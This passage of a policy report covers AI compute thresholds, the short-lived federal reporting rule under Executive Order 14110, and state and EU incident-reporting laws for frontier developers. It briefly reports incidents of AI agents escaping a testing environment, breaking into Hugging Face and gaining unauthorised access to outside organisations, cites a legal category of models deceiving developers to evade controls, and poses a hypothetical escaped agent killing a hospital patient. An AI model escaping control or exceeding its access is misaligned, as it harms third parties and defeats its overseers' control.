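Developers could also use distillation to keep a capable model below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, doubts that this would reliably get around the EU rules, because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. The large teacher model also usually comes first, so regulators can learn from it what the small one may be able to do. This helps less if the teacher's developer is outside their reach, or if the small model's weights are public, since nobody can recall them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may need a lower threshold for this reason.

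Compute thresholds work worst for specialised biological and chemical models. In one experiment, researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to make it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, MegaSyn proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and note that data quality matters much more for these tools. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold low enough to cover most such tools would also cover a great many laboratories, and officials would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological. Rules on specialised models need some other trigger, such as the model's purpose.

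### How many models will cross each threshold?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold to the end of 2028. They started with the world's total compute for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90% of all training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying assumptions such as the largest model's share of the year's training compute.

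The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
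| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 is better evidence, since Epoch AI counted 24. However, Kumar and Manning had entered the size of that year's largest model by hand.

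The early public record supports the forecast for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted 33 models by mid-2025, already above the low end of the range for the end of that year. Only three models have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than the 12 to 38 forecast for the end of 2026. Training runs may have grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed, as GPT-5 suggests, or companies may have stopped publishing the figures. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters more. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 by the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's median, but the two forecasts are not independent, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data.

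### Other ways to choose

A threshold can move with the compute of the largest model. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would cover, for the next three months, every new model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the start of that period. The rule would keep the number of covered models at around 15 a year. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cover GPT-4.5 but not a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, even if models of that size were still as dangerous. The regulator would also need companies to disclose how much compute their largest training runs use. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends a moving threshold, and Hooker would combine one with an index of several risk measures.

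Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI, or plans to. The law would apply to everything the developer builds, including small reasoning models and groups of models that work together. They argue that some of the worst risks do not come from any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run.

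A spending test is also easier for legislators to follow, and it avoids arguments over which operations to count. However, it misses a cheap but dangerous model from a small company, and accountants could dispute what counts as AI research much as engineers dispute what counts as training. A revenue test, which some state laws use, can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition can cover a small model that performs like a large one. But a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will qualify, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if the law applies only once someone finds a dangerous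 ability, developers have a reason not to look for one.

The next table applies five triggers to five kinds of model. The moving threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the capability test uses the one-year definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Moving threshold | $1 billion on research | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Covered | Probably missed | Covered | Covered | Covered at release |
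| o3-mini | Unknown | Probably missed | Unknown | Covered | Covered at release |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered at release |
| Distilled model from a small company | Probably missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered if close to the best |
| University's biological model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed unless it tests biology |

No trigger covers every case, so it makes sense to match each trigger to a duty. Company spending suits duties about security and internal management, which apply to the whole organisation. Compute suits early notice of a large training run, because it is the only one of these measures that provides information about a particular model before it exists. Decisions to restrict a model need capability tests, like the cyber test that Executive Order 14409 already uses.

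### Who can change the thresholds?

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law by issuing a *delegated act*, a rule it makes under the AI Act, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block the change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The threshold therefore matters less in Europe than it first appears.

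In the United States, Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought officials should review them at least every couple of months. The vetoed S.B. 1047 would have let a new state agency change California's threshold. The 10^26 FLOP figure in S.B. 53 is part of the statute, so changing it requires another act of the legislature. The NSA could presumably change the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 without telling the public.

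*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. Congress would be wise to state that power explicitly, because two developments in American law make an agency's own definitions easier to challenge. As LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions doctrine" they expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

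## What happened to the first American reporting rule?

Executive Order 14110 created the first US federal requirement that companies report frontier models, and the requirement lasted less than fifteen months. In that time, the Commerce Department sent companies one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent quarterly reporting rule but never finalized it. Two related rules, on cloud customers and on exports of model weights, had no practical effect.

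### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order required reports from two groups, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report on the model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

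The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had tens of billions of parameters, and performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt it.

The order also set thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own: 10^26 operations for general models, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second for clusters.

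A company's report on a model had three parts:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Companies that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Section 4.2 did not require companies to provide training data or access to the model, and they did not need permission to train or release a model.

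### One survey, with secret answers

The Commerce Department sent its survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had predicted that the duty would apply to OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey required companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety results.

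The public has learned very little about the answers. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) found in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that by July 2024 the department had published almost no details of the requirements beyond those in the order itself. The Defense Production Act, the order's legal basis, forbids officials to publish information from these surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

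Few companies, if any, could have reported a finished model above the main threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department said that training "all or virtually all models in use" had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. The survey therefore probably collected information mostly about plans, security and clusters.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industry surveys, set out the permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

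Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it planned to cross a threshold in the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, or seven to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

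A company that made plans in early April for a September training run would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, about five months ahead. But a company that made its plans on 20 April could have started at once and not reported the run until 15 July. A large cluster can complete a run of this size in about a month, so the run might have finished by then. Companies probably plan most such runs further ahead, but the proposal did not guarantee the government any warning.

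The proposal also changed some of the order's thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Network connections | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
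| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |

Two of these changes would have closed gaps in the order. A company could no longer have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between sites, and the phrase "without sparsity" would have excluded the highest advertised chip speeds from the calculation. BIS still did not specify a numerical precision, so owners of medium-sized clusters would have remained unsure whether the rule applied. The higher network speed would have narrowed the rule, since a cluster with connections of 200 gigabits per second would no longer have counted.

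The rule for models also had a gap, because BIS defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning but did not say whether developers should add together the operations used in each stage. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold, although the model's total was 1.1 × 10^26.

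BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced", and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. Even at $500 an hour, the reports would cost $2.5 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a single training run at the threshold.

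The burden could have been higher than BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours, because BIS did not explain the estimate and could ask about subjects beyond those in the order. It also expected the number of companies to grow. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, warns that the order's requirements could lead companies to hire specialists and delay products, but gives no dollar figures. Reports alone seem unlikely to cause much delay, since a company did not have to wait for the government's approval.

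Some supporters wanted BIS to go further. In its submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for fuller information on red-team results and safety practices, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for employees. The proposal contained no programme of inspections, but the last two measures would have given BIS some way to check what companies told it.

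The Commerce Department never adopted the proposed rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025.

### Could a wartime supply law support the reports?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

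Defenders of the order could point to a long record of such studies. The Commerce Department assessed the AI industry in 1994. A 2018 study of suppliers for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, included more than ten pages on what companies paid for physical and cyber security.

BIS presented its proposal as a continuation of its existing work, and planned to use the clearance it already had for industry surveys. It argued that makers of military equipment would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive, so the government had to know which companies could supply such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. BIS said the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use them.

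Opposition began before the first survey went out. Technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were campaigning against the use of the Act by January 2024, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), a repost of a Politico report. Critics said the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency.

Mehra concedes that section 705 is broad, but argues that information collected under it must serve the Act's purpose of securing goods and services needed for national defence. Presidents had mostly used the Act for tangible goods such as minerals, vaccines and masks, and AI was not in short supply. She would require a clear link between the reports and a specific defence need, a test she takes from an appeals court decision on one of President Clinton's orders. In her view, Biden's order fails this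 test because it also addresses fraud, bias and job losses.

That last point is weak because the passages about fraud, bias and jobs come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 refers to the national defence and critical infrastructure. It required test results on subjects such as biological weapons and software attacks. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to an order from Trump that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her objection is therefore more about how Biden justified the reports than about whether the Act can support them.

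Bullock and colleagues call the critics' public arguments "legally dubious". They note that Section 705 does not require an emergency and that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as any other step. They are less comfortable with the order's demand for reports on an "ongoing basis", because earlier surveys had described an industry at a single point in time. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting such information in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, but it supports the view that permanent reporting was a new use of the power. On this reasoning, the single survey of January 2024 was much easier to defend than the quarterly system.

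No court ruled on the dispute. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the repeal six months later removed the reason to sue. Biden's use of the Act still came up in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the precedent makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act does not cover AI. But the precedent is weak support for forcing a company to supply its technology, because Biden relied on the power to collect information in Title VII, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, the Act's main power of compulsion.

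Critics have also taken the argument to Congress. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt*, the National Taxpayers Union urges lawmakers to consider limits before they renew the Defense Production Act. A pending House bill would change how the Act works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The survey power remained after Biden's order ended. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, but the administration invoked it again in October to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. In November, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. A president could presumably survey AI developers again without a new law, although a permanent reporting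 system would revive the old dispute.

### Reports from cloud providers

Foreign companies can train large models on rented American computers, so the order also directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring reports from cloud providers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024). The proposal relied on a law on economic powers in national emergencies, so the argument over the Defense Production Act did not affect it.

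Under the plan, US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Providers would also have to report a foreign customer's large training run. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology*, this duty would apply if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that a transaction could lead to a model useful for malicious cyber activity.

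Until the department set its own test, the order treated a model as large enough if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's cluster threshold. For a company's reports on its own models and clusters, meeting either threshold was enough to require a report.

The main privacy objection is to the identity checks, because they had no size threshold. A foreign customer would have to provide identification even to rent one small server. Providers would also need to tell foreign customers from American ones, which in practice could mean asking everyone.

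Under the order, foreign resellers would keep their customers' names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets. They would also record the internet addresses customers used and the date and time of each access, to help check who owned the account. The order required limits on other parties' access to these records and let the Commerce Department exempt some providers, resellers and types of account.

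Bureau of Industry and Security officials defended the checks by pointing to similar rules in other industries, but that comparison does not establish how much data a cloud provider should keep. The training reports are easier to justify because they would cover very few customers and a provider would almost certainly notice a rental worth tens of millions of dollars.

The cloud rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to require training reports, but the cloud rule's identity checks are based on a separate order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021.

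### The export rule on model weights

Five days before Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department published a rule on exports of advanced chips that also restricted some model weights. The weight restrictions applied to "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used 10^26 or more operations. Developers would generally have needed a licence to export these weights, which was a much heavier duty than reporting because the government could refuse a licence.

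American export law defines an export broadly. Bullock and colleagues explain that it can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. A company running its model in a foreign data centre would also have had to consider the rule, because it would need a copy of the weights there. Export law generally does not cover software or data that anyone can obtain freely, so the rule excluded models with public weights, however large.

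Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A formal notice and a replacement were to follow.

BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the government's regulatory agenda still listed the formal repeal as unfinished after the withdrawal. Developers have therefore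 been relying on the instruction not to enforce the rule, and the department could reverse that instruction more easily than a formal repeal.

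## What must large developers report now, and what does it cost them?

Congress has not replaced the reporting rule that ended with Executive Order 14110, so large developers now report mainly to three states and the European Union. California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their wording. The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold, and its rules cover more kinds of harm and let the regulator take a model off the market.

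### California's S.B. 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small developer owned by a large technology company counts as large.

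Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the model's supported languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also:

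- publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally;
- review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and of the part outside evaluators played, to its transparency reports;
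- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Under S.B. 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so, as Kodama and Chen point out, the company's published commitments become legally binding. The state can enforce these commitments without writing technical standards. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, and it gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

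The law's definition of an incident is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

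- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A company whose weights are stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft under S.B. 53 until someone is hurt. The definition also poorly fits the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An attack that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

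The California Attorney General can sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it.

### Why California passed a narrower law

S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters, and auditors. Its "kill switch" provision would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

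After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which recommended transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. S.B. 53 includes transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. The law instead requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

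Newsom objected that S.B. 1047, by covering only the largest models, could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. S.B. 53 leaves this objection unresolved. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its opening findings acknowledge that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. The two bills differ mostly in how much they require of developers, and companies had lobbied hardest on that point.

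### New York and Illinois

New York also eased the requirements of its RAISE Act. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said its duties lacked "adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's amended text, Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident. But it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements by regulation.

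New York also has a form of registration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day. For other violations, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

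Illinois requires large AI developers to register every year and, from 2028, to undergo a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of these developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents and checks whether the company has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

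These audits check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. Even so, they give Illinois a check that New York lacks. California relies partly on employees, and bars developers from punishing risk staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act, and the state's office will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

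The table compares the three laws with the EU rules. CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
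| Trigger | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Regular reports | Quarterly risk summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly risk summary and two-yearly disclosure statement to the Department of Financial Services | Quarterly risk summary and yearly disclosure statement to the state emergency agency; redacted audit report to the agency and the Attorney General | Notification of the model to the Commission; technical documentation for regulators |
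| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| What the public sees | Framework, transparency reports, yearly anonymised incident report | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same as California, plus the redacted audit report | Summary of training content; safety framework, sometimes shortened |
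| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

### What the EU requires

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systemic-risk models, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers of these models must notify the Commission of them, evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, as developers of smaller general-purpose models must.

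The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in another way, and it may receive more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Under the Code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a major security breach such as the theft of model weights. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

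The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. A company whose model weights are stolen has five days to tell the AI Office, even if nobody has been hurt and the three states don't require a report.

### The Commission's first requests

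Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying only on what developers tell it.

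Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the first use of these powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

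The AI Office sent requests to developers of some of the most advanced models for information about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It also asked more than 30 other companies for a detailed summary of their training content and an account of how they follow EU copyright rules. These companies had neither published the summary nor joined informal talks about compliance.

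It is not entirely clear that the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but also explains that, for some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". Replying fully is safer for a company, since a false or misleading answer can bring a fine and an incomplete one can lead the AI Office to evaluate the model.

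By October, the names of some recipients were public. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

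Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion may apply to OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a testing environment. If it does, the AI Office would have little power over some of the most worrying incidents, which can happen before a model's release. The state laws avoid this problem because they expressly cover a developer's internal use of its models.

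### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and had revenue of $2 billion last year. It offers the model in all three states and the EU, and it has signed the Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff learn that an AI agent running on the model has escaped their control and shut down a hospital's computers, killing a patient. The agent is still active and could cause more deaths.

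The developer is over every threshold. The death makes this a critical safety incident in all three states and a serious incident in the EU. If every deadline runs from that morning, the developer must file the following reports.

| Deadline | Recipient | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction | Warning of imminent danger to life |
| Wednesday 3 March | European AI Office | First report, if the shutdown seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
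| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | Incident report |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | Incident report |
| Thursday 11 March | European AI Office | First report of the death, if the company has not already sent it |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident report |
| At least every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolving the incident | European AI Office | Updates, then the final report |

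The state reports are short. Each state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company could write one page by Thursday morning and send it to New York, both Illinois offices and California, so California's longer deadline would make little practical difference. The European report takes far more work because the company must find and explain the cause.

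If the company reported nothing, it could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. The total of $3 million is 0.15% of its revenue. Help Net Security reports that the maximum fine for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At 3%, this company could owe $60 million.

Now suppose the company's revenue were $300 million. It would still have to file all the incident reports. But the state laws would not require it to have a framework, quarterly summaries, registration or an audit, and the penalty clauses in California and New York would not apply to it. Its EU duties would not change.

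### What compliance costs

Neither S.B. 53 nor the RAISE Act includes an estimate of compliance costs. For comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its abandoned federal rule would have taken each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. The state laws require more than that rule would have, including a public framework and, in Illinois, an outside audit.

A deliberately high guess is that compliance would take ten people working full time. That is 20,000 hours a year, sixty times the Bureau's figure, and at $500 an hour it would cost $10 million. This is 0.5% of revenue for the company with $2 billion in revenue, and 2% for one just above the $500 million threshold.

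The largest companies were already doing much of this work. According to S.B. 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law also lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the *system card* that many companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks.

State laws impose some costs directly. New York will divide the full cost of running its office among the large developers, and each share could be substantial because so few companies qualify. Illinois charges a registration fee and requires an audit. The audit will probably be the largest new expense, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and have staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

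New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Kodama and Chen see a small difference, since New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", but a company can satisfy both states by writing a single framework to New York's standard. For these documents, opponents of state regulation, including the Trump administration, have a weak case when they complain that a patchwork of laws makes companies do the same work several times.

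The complaint is stronger for the rest of the paperwork. A large developer must register separately in New York and Illinois, on different schedules, and send quarterly summaries to three state offices. Any state could also change its rules, and New York's office can do so without new legislation.

All three laws offer a partial remedy by letting the state recognise a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then also satisfies the state's incident-reporting rules. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report, and Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that also required independent audits. Congress could go further and override the state laws.

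The states' revenue test resolves most of the complaint about small developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP must give the states a page of basic facts about each new model and a report if something goes badly wrong. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, it would already have spent around $70 million on computing for the training run, so the added cost of this paperwork is trivial. A small company is much more likely to face heavy duties in Europe, which has no revenue test and where, by the same estimate, a run at the threshold costs only about $7 million.

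None of the three state laws exempts *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Once copies are public, the developer cannot monitor their use or switch them off. The incident rules partly account for this, because the deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns the relevant facts. A framework is harder to write, since the developer can promise very little about copies that other people run. But an open-weight developer, like any other, needs a framework only if it exceeds both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not reach the compute threshold.

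### Who can see the reports?

The three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them with an ordinary request. California also exempts reports from employees, and Illinois exempts those as well as unredacted audit reports and any auditor's notes that the state receives. New York's exemption cites section 1421 for the risk summaries, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting error. The exemption does not mention disclosure statements, so the public may be able to request the ownership details in them.

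Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

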